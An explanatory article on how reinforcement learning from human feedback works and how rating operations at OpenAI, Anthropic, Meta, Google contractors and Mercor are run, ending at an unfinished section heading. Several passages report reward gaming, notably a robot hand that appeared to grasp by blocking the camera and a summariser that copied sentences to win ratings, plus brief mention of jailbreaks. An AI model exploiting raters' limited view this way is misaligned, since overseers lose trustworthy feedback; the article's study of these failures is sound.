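# Training AI with thousands of human evaluators: ratings, adversarial examples and what the model learns

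## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. The developer pays raters to score or compare the outputs, then fits a second model, called the reward model, to predict the score that people would give an output. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had trained the model with RLHF, and Anthropic, Meta and others have used the method for their own chatbots.

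*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that Lambert was still revising in September 2026, treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the stages that turn a model that merely continues text into a usable assistant. Another part rewards answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems. AI models also supply many of the judgements that once came only from people. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as an advantage over their competitors, though outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI judgements used to train the latest models.

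### Goals that nobody can write down

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that turns what happened into a number. In a video game, the reward can be the score. The agent (the program that acts in the game) tries different actions, and training makes the ones that raised the score more likely.

For many tasks no such formula exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that meets the formula without satisfying the person who wrote it. A kind and useful reply to someone panicking about a presentation is no easier to define.

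People can sometimes demonstrate the task instead, but nobody can show a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move. Recognising good behaviour is usually easier than producing or describing it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same research, describes a simulated hopping robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a backflip they found much less elegant.

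Agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so having a person judge everything they do would cost far too much. The reward model lets a small number of judgements guide all of that practice. Christiano and colleagues reported in the published version of their paper that people had judged about 0.1% of the agent's interactions.

### The loop

With a language model, developers usually begin by training it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies to a question at all. Then the loop starts:

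1. The model produces two or more outputs for the same prompt, the text that a user would type.
2. Raters say which output is better. Each recorded choice between two outputs for the same input is a comparison.
3. The developer fits the reward model to the comparisons. It is typically a copy of the language model with a small added layer that returns a single number.
4. The model answers a further set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
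5. Raters compare outputs from the changed model, and the developer updates the reward model.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, step 3 drew on 33,000 prompts and step 4 on 31,000, by Lambert's account.

Step 4 carries a restraint. Training does not maximise the reward alone but the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{current model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

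The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The developer sets β, the weight on the KL penalty, and a larger value keeps the two models closer together. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer twenty times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points.

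The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models trained without the penalty often end up producing nonsense. This is an extreme case of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

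Step 5 guards against a related problem. A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those that raters have already compared, but training moves the model towards other kinds of output. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over. Fresh comparisons cost money, so developers have to choose how often to collect them. Casper and colleagues observe that collecting them too often wastes information in the existing comparisons, while waiting too long lets training move the model to outputs that the reward model scores unreliably.

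### From comparisons to scores

Raters say only which output is better, while training needs a number for each output. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives output A a score *r*<sub>A</sub> and output B a score *r*<sub>B</sub>, and turns the difference into the probability that a rater prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

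If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it is 1/(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. In chess ratings, the gap between two players' points similarly predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities, and a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

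Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. For each comparison, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores A 1 point above B, the error is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. In the second case, fitting moves the two scores closer together.

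Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make some mistakes however obvious the better choice is. With this adjustment, a difference of 1 gives a 71% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring option, and the chance never exceeds 95%, however large the difference. This accounts for random errors that are equally likely to favor either option, but it doesn't correct for a bias that many raters share.

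The formula also loses information because it cannot represent circular preferences. If raters generally prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason for turning to other methods.

Strength of preference can also be lost. Casper and colleagues imagine a rater who always values option A at 1, but values option B at 10 on 40% of occasions and at 0 on the other 60%, when the rater overlooks its merits. B's average rating is 4, four times A's. Yet the rater prefers A in 60% of comparisons, so the fitted reward model places A about 0.4 points above B. The training signal favors the worse option because the rater often misses B's value, an error that hurried rating could also produce.

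### The 2017 experiments

Before 2017, researchers had trained agents on human scores only in much simpler settings. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. Their agents began by acting at random, so training didn't include the penalty that language models need to keep them from drifting too far from a capable starting model.

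Contractors supplied most of the judgements. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then saw pairs of video clips, each lasting 1 to 2 seconds. Each clip showed part of the agent's trajectory, its sequence of observations and actions during a task. Contractors had to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judging only by what they saw in the clips. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". An answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, and each experiment with human raters required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

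The researchers chose the clip length based on how long raters took to answer. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer ones, the time per answer grew roughly in line with the length. The researchers looked for the shortest clips for which this was true. The few seconds per answer therefore apply to clips whose quality a person can mostly see in that time, and not to a long written answer with an error in its fourth paragraph.

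On the robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were 50 to 100 percent as efficient as the same number of error-free comparisons that a program generated from the true reward. Human comparisons worked better on one task because the instructions asked raters to favour a robot that stood upright, which was a useful hint. On most of the Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons learned about as well as agents trained on automatic comparisons, or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

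The results showed that the method could work but gave less evidence about how dependable it was. Each result with human raters came from a single run, and the authors themselves gave the judgements for two of the robotics tasks and for the backflip. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) reported that Dario Amodei, one of the authors, said the results were limited to very simple environments.

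### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's blog post also described a failure. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and raters watched it through a camera. The hand moved between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters approved, the reward model learned from their mistaken ratings to score that position highly, and further training made it more common. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters judge depth.

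OpenAI showed the case in a short animation and did not report how often this happened, so it is evidence that the mechanism exists but does not show that it is common. It does show why adding raters does not always help. A hundred more people watching through the same camera would have made the same mistake, but a better view solved the problem. Casper and colleagues add that a rater short of time or attention can be in much the same position even when everything relevant is on the screen.

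Standard robotics tasks subtract points for large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. In their 2017 work, Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. A reward model fitted to ratings of such clips is unlikely to learn that a smooth-looking movement strains the machine.

### Why ordinary ratings miss rare failures

Raters saw the hand's failure and misjudged it, but other failures never reach a rater. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary prompt in 100,000. A random sample of 33,000 prompts, the number behind InstructGPT's reward model, would have a 72% chance of containing no such prompt. A product that answers ten million prompts a day would give about a hundred dangerous answers daily.

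Even if one of these prompts is in the sample, it adds a single comparison to tens of thousands. That comparison may not help much because, as Lambert stresses, the chosen output is only better than the alternative. When both outputs are dangerous, the rater picks the less dangerous one, and the comparison alone does not record that both were unacceptable.

An adversarial example is an input that someone writes or searches for because it makes the model fail. Good average performance offers little protection against people who want a model to misbehave, because they choose such inputs deliberately. In a 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues cited superhuman game-playing agents that lost badly to opponents designed to exploit them, and language models that gave way to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Many of these attacks required only access to the model's ordinary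 interface. Developers therefore also use red teaming, organised attempts by people or models to find inputs that produce harmful or forbidden outputs, and can add what they find to the training data.

### The rating, the considered judgement and what people want

A rating is the answer a rater recorded with the time and view available. It can differ from the rater's considered judgement, which is the answer they would give with enough time and information. The two differed in the case of the robot hand, and the white lines helped raters give their considered judgement. More time is not always enough. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. They may have lacked knowledge or a way of knowing where to look.

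Ratings may not reflect what the people affected by a model want, since those people may be neither the raters nor the ones who wrote the raters' instructions. The instructions can reverse a rating. In the 2017 experiments with the racing game Enduro, one instruction sheet told raters to reward the agent for passing other cars, and another told raters to reward it for keeping level with them. A careful rater would correctly give the same clip opposite ratings under the two sheets. Raters also disagree among themselves, and a single reward model treats the disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference wins even if every rater judges carefully.

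Only the rating enters the reward model. Researchers can approximate a rater's considered judgement by showing them the same output again with more time, a second camera angle or an expert's notes. Finding out what people want is harder, because it requires asking the people the model affects or watching what they do afterwards. Product developers can see how long a person stays on a page and whether they close the tab or repeat a question, but Lambert cautions that these signals are also proxies.

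## How large rating operations are run

How closely a rating reflects the rater's considered judgement depends partly on choices the developer makes before the rater sees any output: whom to hire, what to tell them, which outputs to send and whose work to check. OpenAI described these choices in unusual detail in two projects on summarising text, published in 2019 and 2020, the second of which was largely meant to fix problems in the first.

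### Summaries that copied their source

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 language model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Contractors supplied by Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read each text and picked the best of four summaries. Offering four summaries instead of two let the contractors compare more options for each text they read. The researchers explained the task through written instructions and about 100 examples they had judged themselves.

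Raters worked while the model was training. The system kept at least 1,000 rating requests in the queue, paused training when ratings fell behind schedule, and refitted the reward model 19 times as new ratings came in.

After 60,000 ratings each for Reddit posts and news articles, the model had become what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters nevertheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some raters mainly checked whether a summary was copied, as a quick way to confirm its accuracy. They inferred this from the results and did not observe the raters.

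Because ratings were collected live, the reward model might already have learned from a careless rater's work by the time Scale identified that rater. Researchers and raters chose the same Reddit summary 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

### One rating, from hiring to training

The next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), collected ratings in batches instead of live. The researchers sent raters a large batch of comparisons, retrained the models on everything collected so far, and then sent another batch. This left time to check the ratings before training on them.

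OpenAI's researchers first did many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few raters, talked through the disagreements, and wrote instructions for a larger group. They recruited that group through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. It paid by the hour rather than per comparison, which removed one reason to rush, although the speed requirement still put some pressure on raters.

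The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in descending order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. There was no fixed rule for weighing one against another. According to the instructions, raters would learn how to do this through practice and feedback, so part of the standard existed only in the researchers' corrections.

For a smaller set of scores on a 7-point scale, the researchers gave raters more exact instructions in a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an output. A summary that made even one minor claim absent from the post could score at most 5 for accuracy.

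The researchers also decided what raters would read. They started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept those from forums that a general reader could follow. They then narrowed these to posts whose writers had included a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so that length would have less influence on raters' choices. This left 123,169 posts. The summaries in each pair came from various versions of the model and from the people who wrote the posts. The researchers had no systematic plan for choosing the versions and picked whatever seemed best at the time. The choice of summaries limits what the reward model can learn, because raters cannot penalize a kind of mistake that none of the summaries contains.

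Raters worked on a website that OpenAI had built for the task. They first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This step exposed vague sentences, because someone who already knows the post can fill in the missing meaning without noticing. The raters then read the post and marked a 9-point scale that ran from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was.

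Most comparisons went to only one rater. Taking a majority vote of three raters brought the results closer to the researchers' own judgements, but OpenAI usually preferred to spend the money on more comparisons. To check individual raters, it drew 10 to 20 percent of each rater's items from a shared pool. The researchers showed raters where they had disagreed with others, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and occasionally made video calls. They dismissed the weakest performers.

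They also watched for drift, a gradual change in the standards that raters apply. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from an early model and summaries written by people. A shift in raters' preference between the two might have meant that their standards had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant over the months.

Cleaning the data afterwards generally made the reward model less accurate. Excluding raters who often disagreed with the researchers did not help. Low-confidence ratings were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model still did better when they were included. One explanation is that many of the errors were random and partly cancelled out, so removing data reduced its accuracy more than the errors did. The audits may still have helped by teaching raters the standard.

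The researchers trained 3 to 10 copies of the reward model from different random starting points and kept the one that best predicted evaluators' choices in comparisons left out of training. They then used it to train the summariser and included the new summaries in later batches of comparisons. The first reward model was trained on 10,790 comparisons and the second on 41,914. The published dataset contains 64,832.

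After the researchers adjusted for length, raters preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. A similar result in 2019 had hidden a failure. This time the researchers had supervised the raters more closely, and on a sample of comparisons the raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

### What the next three projects changed

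OpenAI's InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to a wide range of requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took most of the reward model's prompts from customers using an earlier version of the model, because they wanted a model that followed the instructions people actually typed. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Ranking four outputs gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so a rater could produce many comparisons after reading a prompt once. These comparisons are not independent, though, because a rater who misunderstood the prompt could get all of them wrong.

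OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors with a test that measured how well they recognised sensitive content and how closely they agreed with researchers. It also hired a separate group whose ratings it did not use for training. This group preferred InstructGPT's outputs about as often as the first group did, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

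Anthropic gave raters more control over the inputs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters chose what to talk about with the model and picked between two replies at each turn. Anthropic collected helpfulness ratings separately from conversations in which people tried to draw out harmful replies. It relied mainly on spot checks of raters' writing and did not exclude people for disagreeing with its researchers. For part of the project, it updated its models about once a week. As the replies improved, raters could compare good replies with better ones, a distinction the early data contained little information about.

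Meta worked on a much larger scale. For Llama 2, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. Raters also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, on four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Ordinary comparisons lose this information. Meta put it back by subtracting a margin *m* from the score difference when it fitted the reward model:

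$$\text{error} = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B-m)}}$$

Suppose a rater chose A over B and the reward model scores A 1 point higher. With no margin, the error is 0.31. If the rater called A much better and the margin is 1, the error rises to 0.69, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

Raters working on the safety data also marked whether both answers were safe, both were unsafe, or only the preferred one was safe. They judged both answers unsafe in about a third of these comparisons, which their preferences alone would not have shown.

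| Project | Raters | Ratings used for the reward model | How the developer checked quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Contractors supplied by Scale AI | Up to 60,000 for each kind of text, each a choice among four summaries | Gave 5% of the questions to five raters each; relied on Scale's checks during training |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge; of the 21 who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino | 64,832 comparisons | Paid training, shared items, re-rating by researchers, feedback and dismissals |
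| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Rankings of four to nine outputs for 33,000 prompts | Entry test; a second group of raters kept out of training |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Workers based in the United States, from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork | About 160,000 comparisons | Spot checks of writing |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | Contractors hired through outside companies | More than 1.4 million comparisons | Entry tests of writing and of agreement with Meta's guidelines |

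The totals count different things, so a larger number does not always mean more information. Reading a Reddit post and choosing among four summaries is a different task from choosing between two chatbot replies.

### Rating what an agent does

A rater can usually see a whole summary at once, but an agent that uses a computer or moves through a simulated room produces a trajectory, a sequence of actions in which one early mistake can spoil everything after it. The rater has to judge individual actions as well as whether the task succeeded, because training works better with information about which action caused the success or failure.

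In the 2017 experiments, each rating covered only the few actions in a short clip. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind later let raters pick out the important moments themselves, in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The researchers recorded people giving instructions to agents in a simulated 3D world. The agents had already learned basic skills by imitating people. Raters watched the recordings and marked each moment when the agent moved towards the goal it had been given or away from it.

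The researchers turned these marks into comparisons between two moments in the same recording. If a rater marked progress at 20 seconds, the moment just after should score higher than the moment just before. Bradley and Terry's formula then applies to the two moments as it does to two chatbot answers.

A reward model fitted in this way can credit an action well before the task ends. Agents trained on it improved on all of the researchers' measures, including the judgements of people who interacted with the agents live. The method assumes that a viewer can recognise progress as it happens, which is reasonable when an agent picks up the right toy but less so when it enters a wrong figure in a spreadsheet and the consequence appears thirty actions later.

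In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 whole trajectories from web-browsing agents. For each one, they recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had caused side effects, and whether it had repeated itself needlessly. The question about side effects let them flag problems that a simple record of success would miss, such as an agent booking the right flight but also signing the user up for a newsletter. The researchers collected these ratings to test automatic judges, not to train agents.

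Suppose an agent takes 40 actions, makes its only mistake at the twelfth, and fails. A single rating of the whole attempt records the failure but not which action caused it. Finding that action then requires comparing many successful and failed attempts during training. A rater who marks the twelfth action provides much more information, but has to follow the whole task closely enough to find it.

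Some recent projects for office work judge the agent mainly by what it produces. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes projects run by Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data. Mercor organises lawyers, consultants, bankers and others into teams that act out the work of a real office. Each team gets its own email, calendar and chat accounts and writes a hundred or more documents about an invented business problem, such as whether a mining company should start building data centres. A second team uses the documents to devise tasks that a model working inside the simulated company fails, then writes an ideal answer and a rubric for each task.

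A rubric of this kind can check whether the final forecast uses the right costs, but it doesn't record that the agent opened the wrong file unless it includes a criterion for that step. Mercor also has people explain step by step, in the style of a chatbot's reasoning, how they reached an ideal answer. This gives the model a good example to follow, but it doesn't rate the steps the model took.

### Project Lily

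OpenAI still pays people to judge ordinary conversations. The fullest recent account comes from leaked documents that Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described for the news site 404 Media. Hundreds of contractors on the project read real prompts from ChatGPT users, sometimes with the whole conversation. A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and does it in three stages:

1. Read the user's prompt.
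2. Summarise what the user seems to want ChatGPT to do.
3. Rate and critique a set of responses that ChatGPT generated.

The second stage resembles the step OpenAI added in 2020, when raters wrote down what a summary meant before they saw the original post. In both cases the rater writes down an interpretation first. A contractor who has written that a user wants reassurance about a medical test, for instance, can judge the responses by how well they provide it. If the interpretation is wrong, the ratings that follow may all be wrong too, but an auditor can see why.

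According to one guide for contractors, an excellent response should "understand the user's intent", help accurately, and use a clear, natural and suitably warm style. The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Contractors therefore have to decide when a warm response becomes flattery.

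Real prompts show what users ask, which solves a problem the 2020 researchers had when they picked suitable Reddit forums. They also contain private information. The dashboard leaves out usernames but sometimes shows a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a model that removes personal details, and acknowledged that the model can miss some. Contractors are told to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise safety concerns.

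Cox saw guides, chat channels, prompts and the rating system, and spoke to one person who worked with the prompts. This is good evidence of what contractors do, but it doesn't show how OpenAI uses their ratings afterwards. OpenAI may fit a reward model to them, use the critiques in some other way, or do both.

Lily is only one part of the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document that puts the number of contractors on some OpenAI projects above ten thousand. Researchers cannot hold video calls with that many people, and contractors audit one another. One guide tells auditors to look for colleagues who have used AI to do their work, to rely on the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and never to tell the person what aroused suspicion. Auditors may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation.

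In 2020, OpenAI showed raters their disagreements to help them improve. Keeping the reasons for a flag secret makes sense when an audit is looking for forbidden use of AI, because explaining them would help raters hide it. But it also means that a rater flagged by mistake learns nothing from the audit.

Developers can hire raters through several companies. Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox worked for Mercor. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that the recruiter Crossing Hurdles has also hired for Lily. In the account on 凤凰网, a writer who answered a Crossing Hurdles advertisement reached a Mercor page, where an AI interviewer questioned her about her CV. Weeks later, Mercor offered her work, subject to a contract, a background check and software that monitored her computer. She joined a chat channel with several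 hundred others.

No one told her which developer would use her work or for what. Mercor's managers called the developer only "the client". Secrecy protects the developer's plans, but it also leaves the rater with little else to go on when the instructions don't cover a case. A rater who knows a chatbot is meant for children, for example, would judge some answers differently from one who doesn't.

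### From general crowds to experts who write rubrics

Amazon Mechanical Turk was until recently the best-known place to hire raters. Businesses used the website to offer small tasks, often for a few cents each, to anyone who had registered. Amazon launched it in 2005 and at one time counted more than 500,000 workers. The company permanently closed the service on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Amazon's two other products for sending data to human reviewers, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, can no longer use those workers.

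Amazon gave no reason in its closure notice beyond "an assessment" of its services. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* reports that Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, told reporters that the site had been in decline and that workers had moved to rival platforms. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* (2026) notes that AI developers now tend to use companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply vetted experts for difficult judgements. The closure fits that change but is weak evidence for it, since people also used Mechanical Turk for surveys, transcription and many other jobs.

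The companies that have taken its place advertise their workers' qualifications. According to 凤凰网, Mercor claims that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. Surge mentions lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court. These marketing claims do not show how many of those people work on a given project or how carefully anyone verified their expertise. Companies have also advertised for chefs, private detectives, archivists and an expert in the humour of young North American teenagers.

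Developers want such people because, according to 凤凰网, the industry worried that chatbots trained on the older ratings had become good at sounding intelligent but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception because a computer can run code and check the result, which lets a model improve by trial and error. No equivalent test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars to write such tests.

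The test is usually a rubric. For a request to review a lease, for example, a lawyer might award 6 points for noticing that the tenant cannot end the lease early and 4 for explaining the deposit, and subtract 5 for citing a law that does not exist. An answer that finds the first problem, ignores the deposit and invents a law earns 1 point out of a possible 10. Unlike a comparison, a rubric shows what was wrong with an answer and allows every answer in a set to score low.

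Writing a rubric can take hours. On the writer's first Mercor project, people invented requests that a user might make, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then made a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Other workers reviewed the results. Some workers in the industry score rubrics, and others use finished rubrics to grade chatbot answers. A developer may accept only requests that its current model fails on. Workers call these "stumpers". They are adversarial examples, but the failures can be ordinary mistakes, such as telling a passenger to change between two railway lines that don't meet.

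Selecting stumpers saves money because the model learns little from tasks it already does well. But it also means that the rubrics cover a different mix of tasks from what people usually request. A developer would underestimate its model if it looked only at results on stumpers, and could neglect ordinary requests if it trained only on them.

Experts now do the most demanding tasks, but people are still needed to read and rate ordinary conversations. For her second project, the same writer judged conversations in which users, apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam, practised English with a chatbot. She assessed whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone.

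### What AI judges do and what people still decide

Automatic checks are most advanced in programming and mathematics. A program can run code or compare an answer with a known solution millions of times without anyone rating each attempt. People still choose the problems and decide what the check should cover. Code can pass every test and still be too confusing for another programmer to maintain.

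AI judges can handle work that has no single correct answer. In an early example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model use written principles to choose the less harmful of two replies, then trained their assistant on those choices. People wrote the principles and still compared replies for helpfulness. This spared raters from reading large amounts of harmful text, but if the judging model misapplied a principle, the mistake could affect every comparison it made.

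Rubrics divide the work in a similar way. For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test of medical answers, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a language model then decided which criteria each answer met. The physicians made the medical judgements in advance, so the model only had to check whether, say, an answer told the user to call an ambulance. HealthBench was built to measure models rather than train them, but a developer can also use rubric scores as a reward in training.

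How well AI judges do this narrower job depends on the task. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and colleagues compared 12 AI judges with human experts on five collections of web tasks, and no single judge was best on all five. Rule-based checks tended to report fewer successes than the experts did. The AI judges date from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a developer would still need human ratings to find out.

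Deccan Herald relayed a report that GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company that manages rating work for Google, was developing AI tools to rate chatbot responses. GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 workers on the rating project, some of whom feared that they had been training their own replacements. The internal company papers cited in the report show that GlobalLogic intended to automate some ratings, but they do not establish that the tools worked or led to the dismissals.

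OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, are not allowed to use AI at all. A developer could get an AI model's opinion of a response in seconds without paying anyone, so the ban suggests that OpenAI expects people to supply something its models do not. That probably includes judgements of tone and of what a user meant, since no program can look up the answer. People also write the principles and rubrics, produce the ideal answers and check the AI judges. Each of these decisions now affects more answers than a single rating did. If the lawyer forgets to include the deposit in the rubric, an AI judge that follows the rubric will not check for the deposit in any answer it scores.

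## What raters report about time limits, training and pay

In their papers, developers describe how carefully they wanted raters to work. Since 2023, raters have told reporters, lawmakers and researchers that they often had too little time to work that carefully.

### Fifteen minutes for two answers

In September 2025, the Guardian published interviews with ten GlobalLogic raters who judged answers from Google's AI products. They said the time limit for tasks with responses of about 500 words each had dropped from 30 minutes to 15. In *AI Grunt Work*, a Futurism article about the interviews, Tangermann writes that many raters also faced poor working conditions and extremely disturbing content.

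Ten interviews cannot show how many raters lost half their time. Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contracting companies, according to an estimate published by The Nation (2025). GlobalLogic declined to comment for that article.

The Guardian's figures do allow a rough time budget. Suppose a rater has to compare two 500-word answers, and assume that:

- the rater reads 250 words a minute, so the two answers take 4 minutes;
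- reading the user's prompt takes 1 minute, and choosing a rating and writing a short reason takes 3;
- checking a factual claim takes 2 minutes, enough for a web search and a look at a page or two;
- each answer contains 10 claims worth checking.

Reading and writing take 8 minutes. A 30-minute limit therefore leaves 22 minutes for checking, enough for 11 of the 20 claims. A 15-minute limit leaves 7 minutes, enough for 3. Halving the limit removes almost three quarters of the checks because reading and writing still take as long as before.

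The time per claim is the least certain assumption. Some claims take seconds to confirm, while a drug dose or a point of state law may take much longer.

| Minutes to check one claim | Claims checked in 30 minutes | Claims checked in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 20 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

If one of the 20 claims is false and a rater checks claims at random, spending 2 minutes on each, the rater has a 55% chance of finding the false one under the longer limit and a 15% chance under the shorter. Raters who know the subject can do better by first checking whatever looks wrong, but that won't help if the false claim sounds right. A rater who misses it has to choose between the answers based on what they can judge by reading alone, such as clarity and tone.

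### What Google asked raters to check

Short deadlines were already a complaint when Google was preparing Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. For the Bloomberg article *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) interviewed six contract workers and saw some of their instructions. Deadlines could be as short as three minutes, and a rater would need two minutes to read a 500-word answer. Workers without specific expertise had to assess answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws.

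The instructions told raters to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, but to judge this from "current knowledge or quick web search". They also said that rating helpfulness did not require a rigorous fact check. One example answer, about Michael Jackson, dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines treated this as a minor error in an answer about who he was. That is defensible for one date, but a rater could follow such instructions exactly and still miss a more serious error that a quick search didn't reveal.

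Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's products for the contracting company Appen, had written to Congress that May, warning that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), he later said that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten to verify. He said an automated system could lock out raters who took too long, possibly for days or weeks. Raters could return tasks that allowed too little time, but returning too many could also get them locked out.

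Google disputed that an AI flagged raters for exceeding time targets, and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. It also told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. Appen did not respond to her. Appen had dismissed six raters, including Stackhouse, citing business conditions. They filed a complaint alleging that Appen had punished them for organising, and they had their jobs back before the end of June. In September, US lawmakers wrote to nine companies about data workers' conditions, according to *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023).

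Stackhouse knew about the deadlines firsthand, but not how they affected Bard. The contractors Alba interviewed didn't know which model had produced the answers they rated or where their ratings went. No rater's account connects a hurried rating to a chatbot's later answer. To make that connection, someone would have to collect ratings of the same answers under short and long deadlines, train a model on each set and compare the results. Controlled experiments have measured how time limits affect people's judgements, but that is only the first part of the comparison.

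Google also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". If Google uses them only to measure its models, an error that a rater misses makes a model look better than it is but doesn't directly train it. The missed error could still affect the product if Google used those measurements to choose between two versions.

### Rating answers outside one's expertise

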